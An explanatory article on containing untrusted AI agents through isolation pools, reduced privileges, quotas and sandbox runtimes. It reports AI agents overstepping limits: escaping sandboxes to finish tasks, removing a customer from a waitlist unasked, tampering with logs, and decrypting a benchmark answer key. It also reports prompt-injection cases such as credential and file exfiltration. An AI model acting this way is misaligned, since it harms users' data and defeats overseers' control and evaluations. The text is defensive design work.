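# Isolation pools for untrusted AI agents: default trust, reduced privileges and quotas

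## What an isolation pool is and what it is for

An isolation pool is a set of computing resources that an organisation keeps apart from its other systems, with its own permissions, data access and usage limits. It can be used to hold AI agents that the organisation does not yet trust. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools (a database query, a web request, a payment function) until it judges its task done. An agent is untrusted when nobody has sufficient grounds to rely on its good behaviour, though it may well be harmless. The vocabulary has not settled, and security agencies and cloud vendors describe much the same arrangement as segmentation, enclaves, priority tiers or bulkheads.

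As an example, an invented online retailer runs three agents. All its numbers are illustrative. The refund agent, in use for a year, reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds. The analytics agent was added this week and answers staff questions by writing queries against the sales database. The inbox agent reads and sorts customers' email and drafts replies. The refund agent and the checkout software are trusted workloads, meaning services the retailer has decided to protect.

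### Why an agent is hard to vouch for

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents on the cluster-management system Kubernetes, describes the loop. The agent receives a goal. It then reasons over its context (the text in front of the model), picks a tool and its arguments, and observes the result, repeating these steps until it decides it has met the goal. The refund agent might fetch an order on one turn, check the delivery record on the next and then issue a payment. Whatever a tool returns is added to the context and stays there while the model picks its next call.

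Anything an AI agent reads can change what it does. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a CV with hidden text telling a screening model to approve the applicant. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, but parameterised queries prevent it by ensuring that the database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the vulnerability.

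Training does lower the odds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a benchmark of such attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 (since superseded), the attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anyone with an email address can make that many attempts on an agent that reads an inbox. The same article describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The prompt asked the agent, among routine setup steps, to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect.

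The other difficulty is that the model chooses its actions at run time, so a reviewer cannot read an agent's sequence of calls in advance, as they could read an ordinary program to work out what it is able to do. This can go wrong even without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

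Podala Narasimha concludes that "the model is not a security boundary" and designs every control on the assumption that an attacker already directs the agent. No measurements accompany the design, so the conclusion is an argument rather than a finding, but Anthropic's result in 24 of 25 runs supports it well.

### Blast radius

Even if nobody can guarantee what an agent will do, an operator can limit the harm it can do. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could cause. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but every new permission increases the possible damage. This possible damage is called the blast radius, which is the most harm an agent could do if someone misused everything it controls.

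Suppose the retailer's refund agent can make up to 500 payments a day of up to £200 each. Its financial blast radius is £100,000 a day, even if it has behaved well for a year. Halving the chance of a hijack doesn't change that figure, but cutting the limit to 50 payments a day reduces it to £10,000.

The obvious alternative is to have a person approve each risky step, which Anthropic tried in Claude Code. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Most of the requests were presumably fine, so that rate alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The company has since put most of its engineering effort into limiting what an agent can reach.

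The Australian Cyber Security Centre and Anthropic both want to limit the damage an agent can do, but they differ on how much access to allow inside those boundaries. The centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services.

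### The four parts of a pool

Separate machines limit how far a compromise spreads. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical support agent similar to the retailer's. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without checking its permissions, and an attacker compromises it. Because the agents share a poorly divided environment, the attacker can then move into the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the agents ran on separate machines with the network between them closed, the attacker would reach only the support agent and whatever it can call. Containers and virtual machines differ in how strongly they isolate agents.

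Reduced privileges limit the wrongful actions an agent can take. A privilege is permission for a type of action, such as writing to a database or sending traffic out of the pool (egress). In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An agent with write access only to the software directories could not have deleted them, even if it had judged the request legitimate.

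Reducing privileges does little to prevent disclosure, so a pool also narrows the data scope, the records and fields an agent can read. An analytics agent with read-only access to the full customer table can still leak all of it. If the table it sees has no names or addresses, an injected instruction cannot extract them from it. The same reasoning applies to passwords and keys. Anthropic keeps credentials out of the sandbox in its desktop product, Claude Cowork, so that code running there has none to steal.

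Finally, a quota is an enforced ceiling on how much of a resource an agent or a pool may use, such as processor time, model calls, database queries or refunds per day. The agencies describe a group of agents that, through a small flaw in coordination, keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until system resources run short. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. The reasoning is sound, although none of these sources includes a count of incidents. Quotas also slow theft by limiting how many rows or refunds a thief can take per hour.

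### Two purposes that can come apart

An isolation pool has two purposes, and a design can achieve either without the other. The pool contains the damage an untrusted agent could do, and it protects other workloads from starvation, which occurs when a workload can't get the resources it needs because others are taking them.

Suppose the retailer puts the analytics agent on its own machines, gives it read-only access and strips personal details from the data. A manager asks a vague question, and the agent calls its model in a loop all afternoon. It doesn't corrupt or leak anything, but both agents call their models through one account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's guidance page *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* warns that all agents in an account draw on the same model capacity. The refund agent's calls start to fail while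 its own machines are nearly idle. The pool contained the analytics agent, but the agent still starved the refund agent through a shared service (a system that more than one pool can reach). AWS recommends tracking each agent's consumption, controlling which agents can call which models, and buying fixed capacity for agents that cannot wait.

Suppose the retailer gives the inbox agent its own machines and strict limits on processor time and model calls, but lets it keep a key to the customer database and send email. One email containing injected instructions can then make the agent export the customer list with a single query and send it out in a single message, without slowing any other workload.

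Something like this happened to Claude Cowork, which ran inside a virtual machine that could send traffic only to approved destinations. These had to include Anthropic's API. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. Anthropic concedes that the sandbox worked and the data still got out, because approving a destination had meant approving every function available there. Anthropic fixed this with a filter that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

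These failures need different tests. To test containment, an operator should look for the worst single action the agent's permissions allow. To test for starvation, the operator should watch how the other workloads perform while the agent runs at full load.

### Sandboxes, roles and queues

A sandbox encloses one agent, or one session of one agent. When Claude runs code for a user of the claude.ai website, for example, it does so in a container whose files last only for that session. A pool is a class of agents under a common policy and a common budget, and it will usually contain many sandboxes. The budget matters because agents multiply. Forty sandboxed agents can each stay within a modest limit and together exhaust the database, and only a ceiling on the whole group prevents that. (Engineers also speak of "warm pools", meaning a stock of sandboxes started in advance to save waiting time.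 These have nothing to do with trust.)

An access role is a list of permissions attached to an identity. It determines whether an analytics agent may query the sales table, but not which machine the agent runs on or how many queries it sends. Roles are also often coarse. Podala Narasimha points out that the role system in Kubernetes can allow an agent to change the number of running copies of a service but cannot, by itself, prevent the agent from setting that number to zero. If two agents with different roles share a machine, a hijacked one may be able to steal the other's credentials and act under its role.

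A priority queue sets the order in which work runs when capacity is short, but it does not reject any of that work. When the queue is empty, even the lowest-priority agent gets all the capacity it requests and uses it with whatever permissions it holds. The workloads also share the queue, and AWS prefers separate pools because they leave no common scheduler through which one group could disturb another.

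### Older ideas behind the pool

These ideas are much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Levchenko's 2017 university lecture, *Principles*). The main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, now called the blast radius. The paper also distinguished complete isolation, where no information or control can flow between compartments, from confinement, where a borrowed program may use data but cannot release it. Despite its name, an isolation pool aims for something closer to confinement, because an agent needs data and tools to do its work.

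*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, and had no way to keep them apart. Hardy proposed giving a program a single token for each file, called a capability, that both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it.

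The inbox agent is in the compiler's position because it acts with the retailer's authority on text from strangers. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that any remedy like Hardy's will fix this. The remaining option is to give the agent less authority to misuse. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who writes to the retailer cannot issue refunds, so the agent reading the stranger's email should not be able to either.

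Protection against starvation comes from an earlier pattern, the bulkhead, named after the partitions that keep a holed ship afloat. Nygard's 2007 handbook *Release It!* has a chapter on stability patterns of this kind. Nygard's talk *Failure Comes in Flavors* gives an example in which two services, Foo and Bar, both depend on a third, Baz. A surge of demand or bad code in Foo uses up Baz's capacity and takes Bar down too. If Foo and Bar each have their own pool of Baz servers, a surge in Foo harms only Foo. Nygard also suggests a single "non-priority" partition, which is like a restricted pool but without the reduced permissions. The drawback of separate pools is that one cannot borrow another's idle capacity, and Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* advises against the design where a project cannot accept that waste.

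### Three pools for the retailer

The retailer might divide its agents as follows. The quotas are shares of an account that allows a million tokens a minute.

| Pool | Agents at the start | Actions | Data scope | Quota for the pool (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Analytics, inbox | Read and draft; no changes to live systems; no egress except to the model | Analytics: sales without names or addresses. Inbox: the email in hand | 100,000 tokens a minute |
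| Standard | None yet | Changes that a member of staff approves | Customer records without payment details | 300,000 tokens a minute |
| Trusted | Refund | Refunds up to £200 each, 500 a day | Orders, deliveries, payment status | 600,000 tokens a minute, reserved |

An agent's trust level determines which pool it belongs to. The standard pool is empty at first because it is where the analytics agent would go if promoted to a higher trust level. Until then, the analytics and inbox agents share a budget and a ceiling on permissions, but each has its own sandbox and data scope, so someone who hijacks the inbox agent does not also get the sales figures. Either agent can still use up the shared budget. If the analytics agent spends all 100,000 tokens in the first ten seconds of a minute, the inbox agent has to wait for the next minute, while the refund agent keeps running.

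## Which agents count as untrusted, and why new ones start there

The retailer's restricted pool holds two agents. The analytics agent is there because it arrived this week, and it can leave once it has built up a good record. The inbox agent reads messages written by strangers, so it should stay in the pool however good its record is.

### Three grounds for distrust

The operator of an agent with no track record has only test results to judge it by. The analytics agent may be excellent, but nobody has yet watched it answer the retailer's staff using the retailer's data. Observation provides the missing evidence, as long as the agent's later work resembles the work people watched.

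Unstable behaviour is a different fault, in which an agent gives different results on repeated runs or breaks when someone renames a database column. Experimental agents are the usual case, because their developers keep changing the prompts and tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure one part of this by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten on every task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. The score therefore measures how well one run predicts the next, which matters when judging an agent by its track record. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability,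 though the gap may have changed with the newer models released since.

The last reason to count an agent as untrusted is that outsiders can influence its instructions, and a good track record doesn't change this. Past behaviour is a guide only to similar conditions, and an attacker will try to create different ones. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that attackers who could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For the retailer, a year of harmless email is similarly weak evidence that an agent would resist an attack. A high reliability score wouldn't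 help either, because Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements.

### Capability is a separate matter

A capable agent shouldn't necessarily be trusted with much. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil grades its agents on two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. The capability grade caps the permission level, which the company chooses according to the risk and how easily people could reverse a mistake.

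One of its systems finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and starts jobs to fill them. It could do all this unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad job can corrupt data that other systems use. Another system could carry out tasks on oil and gas wells under supervision, but the company lets it only advise engineers, since nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. The company restricted both systems without any complaint about their competence. The paper doesn't report whether these limits prevented any harm.

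Capability can be a reason to trust an agent less. Anthropic observes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

### Agent, version, skill or session

The simplest scheme attaches a trust level to an agent's name, so a refund agent with a good record keeps its trust level even if its model or duties change. Several recent designs define trust more narrowly. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), trust attaches to individual skills, so a sales agent can qualify leads with full autonomy while it only shadows contract negotiations on the same call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of a lasting agent identity. OpenAI's *Agent security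 in the enterprise* (2026) treats identity as a combination of the software behind the agent, the running process, the task, and often the session.

These proposals are more compatible than they seem, because each reason for distrust applies to something different. Lack of a record applies to a version, meaning one combination of model, prompt and tools. Instability applies to a version doing a particular job, since an agent may be steady at looking up orders and erratic at settling disputes. Outside influence applies to a session. The influence starts when a stranger's text enters the context and ends when the operator discards that context, or later if the agent has saved any of the text to memory.

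Paperclip is a platform for running AI agents at work. According to its *Trust & Low-Trust Review*, it checks the trust settings of the agent, the project, the individual piece of work and the run, then applies the narrowest limits it finds, so a setting at one level can tighten the limits but can't loosen them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An operator can judge a session by whether it combines the three properties that Willison (2025) names in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can then plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three properties prevents this theft. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

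The trifecta covers only theft of data. An injected instruction can also make an agent delete records or pay out money, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to these cases. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, the rule allows an agent no more than two of the following in one session:

- processing untrustworthy inputs
- access to sensitive systems or private data
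- changing state or communicating externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. The properties can also change during a session. An agent might browse the internet and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate at the same moment.

Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the retailer's inbox agent. Its operator could let it read email only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or stop it from sending anything to strangers until a person has checked the draft. The retailer can't use the first option, because most of its customers are strangers. It uses the other two, so the inbox agent sees only the email it is handling, and staff send the replies.

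Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and can change state may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters, so an agent without access to them can only change things of no consequence. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

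The reply is fair, but it depends heavily on how the operator classifies its systems. Suppose the inbox agent could see no customer records but could send email from the retailer's address. It would appear to have only two of the properties, but an attacker could still use it to send customers false payment demands. The rule covers this case only if the retailer classifies its own mail server as sensitive. Operators can also easily miss untrusted input. A sales database with no names may still contain gift messages and delivery notes that customers typed, and the analytics agent reads those.

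The Rule of Two is also limited to outside influence. Meta warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A new, erratic agent can therefore satisfy it fully.

### A stranger's message, a new model and a helper

The refund agent is the hardest of the retailer's three agents to classify. It reads customers' messages, sees payment records and pays out money, so under Meta's rule it should not run unsupervised, however good its record over the past year. That record justifies reserving capacity for it so that other agents can't use up the resources it needs, but is poor evidence of how it will handle a cleverly written complaint.

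The retailer could split the work between two sessions. One would read the complaint and pass on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The other, which never sees the customer's words, would check the delivery record and pay the refund. Anthropic describes a similar use of sub-agents, which return structured facts to the main agent instead of raw text. A customer could still lie about a missing parcel, but the retailer faced that kind of refund fraud before it had any agents.

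Suppose the retailer gives the refund agent a new model and keeps its instructions, memory and tools. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this kind of change with three open-weight models in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated domains. With everything outside the model unchanged, some swaps changed the agent's behaviour significantly and others did not. All three models produced statements of full compliance with the policy, but their decisions under pressure differed. The retailer therefore has to watch what the new agent does, because asking it whether it will follow the refund rules does not test whether it will.

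Old memories do carry some behaviour over to a new model. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a small model that inherited a larger model's history performed about 35 percentage points better than when it handled every session from scratch, and its reasoning shifted towards the larger model's. This is somewhat reassuring if the old agent behaved well, but the shift was only partial, so the new agent can't be treated as the same one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model version changes and reinstating it only after it passes fresh tests. Suspension would stop refunds, so the retailer might prefer to keep the old version running while it tests the new one.

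The operator may not know that the model behind an agent has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. A provider can point a model name at an updated model without telling anyone, so an agent's track record is more useful if the operator has kept the agent on one exact version.

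A helper that a trusted agent starts for part of its task shouldn't automatically get its parent's trust level. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that privileges should shrink as agents pass work on, and AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives a delegated action the lowest trust level in the chain. The parent's record is reasonable evidence about a helper that runs the same version on the same kind of work, but a helper with a new prompt or new tools has no record.

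The main agent can also place too much trust in what a helper reports back. Anthropic warns that if the main agent treats a helper's output as more reliable than raw tool results because it came from "us", an attacker gains a new way in. A helper that has read a hostile web page can pass on the hostile instruction in its summary. To deal with this, Paperclip quarantines whatever a low-trust agent writes. More trusted agents see a placeholder until a trusted reviewer has approved a cleaned version.

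### The argument for a low default

The argument for starting new agents in the restricted pool has three premises: the operator has little evidence about a new agent, trusting a bad agent does more harm than restricting a good one, and the operator can raise trust later but can't recall a leaked customer list. If all three hold, it makes sense to start with low trust and accept some lost work while evidence comes in.

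OpenAI's guide gives much the same advice, and AWS starts every agent in its lowest tier regardless of its test results. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent can only observe at first. Paperclip instead starts new agents at the standard level to keep ordinary work fast. Operators opt in to low trust for work on outside input, such as a stranger's code or a customer's ticket.

The disagreement is really about the second premise, and some arithmetic helps. Let q be the chance that the agent turns out bad and does its damage during a given period. Without restriction, the expected loss is q times the damage the agent could do with full permissions. With restriction, it is q times the smaller damage the agent could do from inside the pool, plus C, the cost of the restriction in lost work. If L is the difference between the two damages, restriction pays when

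qL > C.

Suppose a month in the restricted pool costs the retailer £2,000 in staff time and avoids a possible £500,000 loss from a leaked customer database (both figures are illustrative). The retailer should restrict the analytics agent if it thinks the chance of that loss within the month is above 2,000 / 500,000, or 0.4%.

Showing that the chance is lower takes a lot of evidence. After n independent trials with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out 0.4% therefore takes about 750 trials without a failure, and each trial lasts a month because q covers a month's work. No operator will have that record for one agent. Tests designed to provoke failures can help, as can other companies' experience with the same version. Reducing L is often easier. If the retailer cuts the possible loss to £50,000 by removing names and addresses from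 the data, the threshold rises to 4%.

For agents that read outsiders' text, published attack rates give a rough idea of q. The benchmark rate for Claude Opus 4.7 is about 0.1% on one attempt, which is below the retailer's threshold, and 5–6% after 100, which is above it. In a more recent test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the outside firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models with auto mode on, a setting in which a classifier checks each action. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, they would only rule out success rates above about 0.42%. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent, and 72 scenarios rule out only rates above about 4%. An attacker who studied these defences might also do better than the attacks in the test, which were designed for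 an older model.

Willison, writing about the same results, wanted more independent confirmation. One worry is that a software package could include a routine-looking instruction for the agent to run a second package before testing, and that the second package would steal the data.

The rule doesn't always favour restriction. If a new agent only drafts product descriptions for staff to edit, the worst outcome might cost £1,000, so spending £2,000 to avoid it isn't worthwhile at any value of q. *Intelligent AI Delegation* likewise allows standing permissions for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse. Low default trust therefore makes sense for agents that could do serious harm but is needlessly expensive for the rest.

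### Urgent work and missing evidence

Suppose a warehouse fire leaves thousands of orders undelivered, and the retailer wants a new agent to issue refunds immediately. If delay costs £50,000, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 10%, and the retailer may reasonably decide to take the risk. The danger is that the agent keeps its extra permissions after the emergency ends. OpenAI's guide recommends grants that expire instead of a standing increase in authority. The retailer could also limit the agent to the affected orders and cap the total it can pay, which reduces L without stopping the work.

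A harder objection is that the restricted pool can't produce the evidence an operator most needs. If an agent has only read data for six months, its record doesn't show how it will behave when it can change data.

The usual answer is to let the agent propose an action while a person carries it out. Zheng and colleagues suggest this option for their data-gap system, which would recommend repairs at first. The company could then let it make them under supervision as confidence grew. Operators can also let an agent act on fake data, as Anthropic suggests for unfamiliar connectors. Both methods show whether the agent chooses sensible actions, but they don't fully show what it would do with real permissions, particularly as Anthropic has caught a Claude model identifying the benchmark it was taking and decrypting the answer key. Some evidence can come only from granting limited real permissions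 and watching what the agent does. The objection is therefore right about the limits of the pool, but it doesn't justify giving a new agent every permission at once.

### Asking a person each time

Anthropic's figures suggest that giving an agent broad permissions and having someone approve each step is a weak alternative to restricting it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier count. To test whether people notice a dangerous request, it hired 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt was changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

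Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and the testers may have taken less care because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the gap between the testers' 13.6% catch rate and the classifier's 89% is large. If reviewers catch a share d of the harmful actions, restricting the agent avoids (1 − d)L of damage instead of L. The retailer's threshold therefore rises from 0.4% to only about 0.46% at the testers' rate, and would rise to about 3.6% at the classifier's. The latter is a real improvement, but hardly enough to justify giving a new agent access to the customer database.

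People do better when they face fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A boundary around the agent helps reduce the number of decisions. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that allowed changes inside the user's workspace and blocked network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. The retailer could do the same by letting the analytics agent run any query on the masked data and asking a manager only when the agent requests something outside the pool.

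Approval also fails as a safeguard when the attacker has fooled the person approving. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a request to approve the next step would have gone to the employee who had pasted in the attacker's prompt. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked: keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them, and blocking the outgoing message no matter who asked for it.

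## Separating the machines an agent runs on

Keeping credentials and outgoing traffic out of an agent's reach requires a boundary around the machine it runs on. The most useful way to describe a boundary is by what an attacker would have to break to cross it, assuming the worst case, in which the attacker already controls the agent and can run any program inside. Stronger boundaries usually require more start-up time, memory or administration.

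### Boundaries that share a kernel

The lightest boundary is a separate process. The kernel, the core of an operating system, already keeps running programs out of each other's memory. A process sandbox adds rules about which files and network addresses a program may use and which system calls (requests to the kernel, such as to open a file) it may make. *Sandlock* (2026) builds such a sandbox from ordinary Linux features, without administrator rights. It is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, because an agent may run scripts that finish in 50. A sandboxed program can escape only through a gap in the rules or a kernel flaw that it can reach through a permitted call.

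A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, so the program appears to have a machine to itself. However, all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container affects them all. Containers are popular because they add little overhead. Measurements by Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* imply that a container starts in about 0.03 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for a conventional virtual machine.

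*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of break-outs through misconfiguration, excess privileges and kernel flaws. Claude Mythos Preview has since saturated the benchmark, so an operator shouldn't expect a container with a known weakness to hold a capable model.

Whether a container is enough depends on what the agent can run. NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* accepts containers for a hosted model that only answers requests, but calls for at least a single-user virtual machine for an agent that writes and runs its own code. The distinction makes sense because an attacker who can run code can try any system call the container permits, while one who can only choose among fixed tools has few ways to probe the kernel. A container may be enough for the retailer's analytics agent if it only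 queries a database, but the agent needs something stronger if it also runs Python scripts to draw charts.

### Boundaries with a second kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. This kernel is an ordinary program called Sentry. It handles the container's system calls itself and makes a much narrower set of calls to the host. An attacker would normally have to find a flaw in Sentry and then another in the host kernel, using only the calls Sentry can make. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates this below full virtualization, since gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so some programs won't run in it.

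The slowdown matters little for most agents. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where gVisor added roughly 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a call to the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds. Sequential file reads slowed by about 20–40%, a noticeable delay for an agent that scans large data files. Start-up can be slower too. *Agent Sandbox on EKS*, AWS's guide to running agents on its Kubernetes service, warns of a 60–90 second wait for the first gVisor workload on each machine.

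A lightweight virtual machine runs its own full kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, isolates it from the others. An agent that takes over its kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. To escape, it has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in the simulated disks and network cards that the virtual machine uses. Firecracker, a stripped-down program for running virtual machines, simulates only a few such devices. According to *Tracekit Box*, it starts a virtual machine in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Kata Containers wraps each container in a virtual machine, which takes some extra memory and start-up time.

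In November 2026 AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which give individual container workloads their own virtual machines. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes*, reports that each sandbox runs beside the customer's rented machine instead of inside it, and that AWS does not charge extra. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that sandboxes have no direct access to graphics processors, are limited to five per virtual processor, and get half the compute on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. Forty sandboxes would need at least eight virtual processors, however little work they did. On those two-thread machines, a busy agent might need twice the capacity for the same work.

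### A separate cluster or account

A stronger kernel boundary makes escape harder, and a separate cluster or cloud account limits what an agent can reach if it does escape. A cluster is a group of machines under one control system. If the restricted pool has its own cluster, an agent that takes over that cluster's control system can't use it to stop the refund agent in another cluster. To reach the other cluster, the agent would have to steal a credential that works there, exploit a network link between the two, or break the cloud provider's separation between customers.

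A separate account can also help prevent starvation. If the restricted pool had its own AWS account, a runaway loop in the analytics agent would use up only that account's model capacity, and the refund agent's calls would still go through.

The main drawback is extra administration, because every setting now exists in several places. Maiti found that agents on separate machines had ended up with different software versions and inconsistent security controls. A fix that staff apply to one cluster and forget on another leaves the second vulnerable, so separation works best when the operator generates every cluster's settings from one source.

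An operator can also split a single agent across two organisations. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup where Anthropic hosts the model and the agent's loop, while tool calls run in a small virtual machine on infrastructure the customer controls. The customer decides what software and network access that machine has. The strictest option is a dedicated physical machine, which NVIDIA reserves for the most demanding cases.

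### Confidential virtual machines

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects the machine's memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor. A customer can then run sensitive work in a cloud without trusting its operator. An isolation pool needs to protect the host and other systems from the agent, and a confidential virtual machine does little by itself to limit what a hostile agent can do outside it.

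*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the agent in one confidential machine and its supervisor, the program that enforces the rules, in another. The design responds to incidents in which agents had escaped from containers and virtual machines and, in some cases, tampered with logs. When the agent opens a connection, a small process beside it passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the request against the policy, opens the connection itself and swaps the agent's dummy password for the real one. An agent that took over its whole machine, including the kernel, would still have only this route to files and the network. To get past it, the agent would have to break the supervisor, the processor or the processor's firmware.

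The supervisor also logs each connection and file operation, and copies the records to an outside ledger that accepts additions but not changes. An attacker who later broke into the supervisor could falsify new entries but couldn't rewrite the old ones.

The researchers ran 12 agent tasks six times each. Average completion time rose by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and the outside ledger added another 4%. Local work took 33% longer, but users would notice this less because waiting for the model took up most of each task. Data transfer between the agent and its supervisor was 51–70% slower than in the ordinary setup.

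The 7% is only a rough guide. The agents took different numbers of steps from run to run, which is probably why tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster under Airlock. Also, no commercial processor with the necessary features was available, so the researchers used a development board that imitates those features in software.

### Building a restricted pool on Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, on machines called nodes. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 reference architecture contains most of what the retailer would need to build its restricted pool:

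1. Create a namespace for the pool. A namespace is a named division of the cluster to which an operator can attach rules. This one should grant its agents no permissions over the cluster, and should forbid pods that run in privileged mode or open the node's own files.
2. Reserve nodes for the pool. Pods from different namespaces can otherwise run on the same node and share its kernel. With separate nodes, an agent that escapes from its sandbox doesn't land on the refund agent's machine.
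3. Choose a stronger runtime. A single field in the pod's description, the runtime class, tells Kubernetes to use gVisor or a virtual machine instead of an ordinary container.
4. Turn off the service token. By default, Kubernetes gives each pod a token for calling the cluster's control system. A sandbox that only runs code doesn't need one.
5. Block all network traffic in both directions, then open only the routes the agents need.
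6. Limit each sandbox's processor time, memory and disk space. The example in the architecture allows one processor, one gibibyte of memory and half a gibibyte of disk.
7. Start a new sandbox for each session and delete it afterwards, so that files from one customer's email can't affect the next.
8. Keep some sandboxes ready in a warm pool, because starting one from scratch for every session can be slow.

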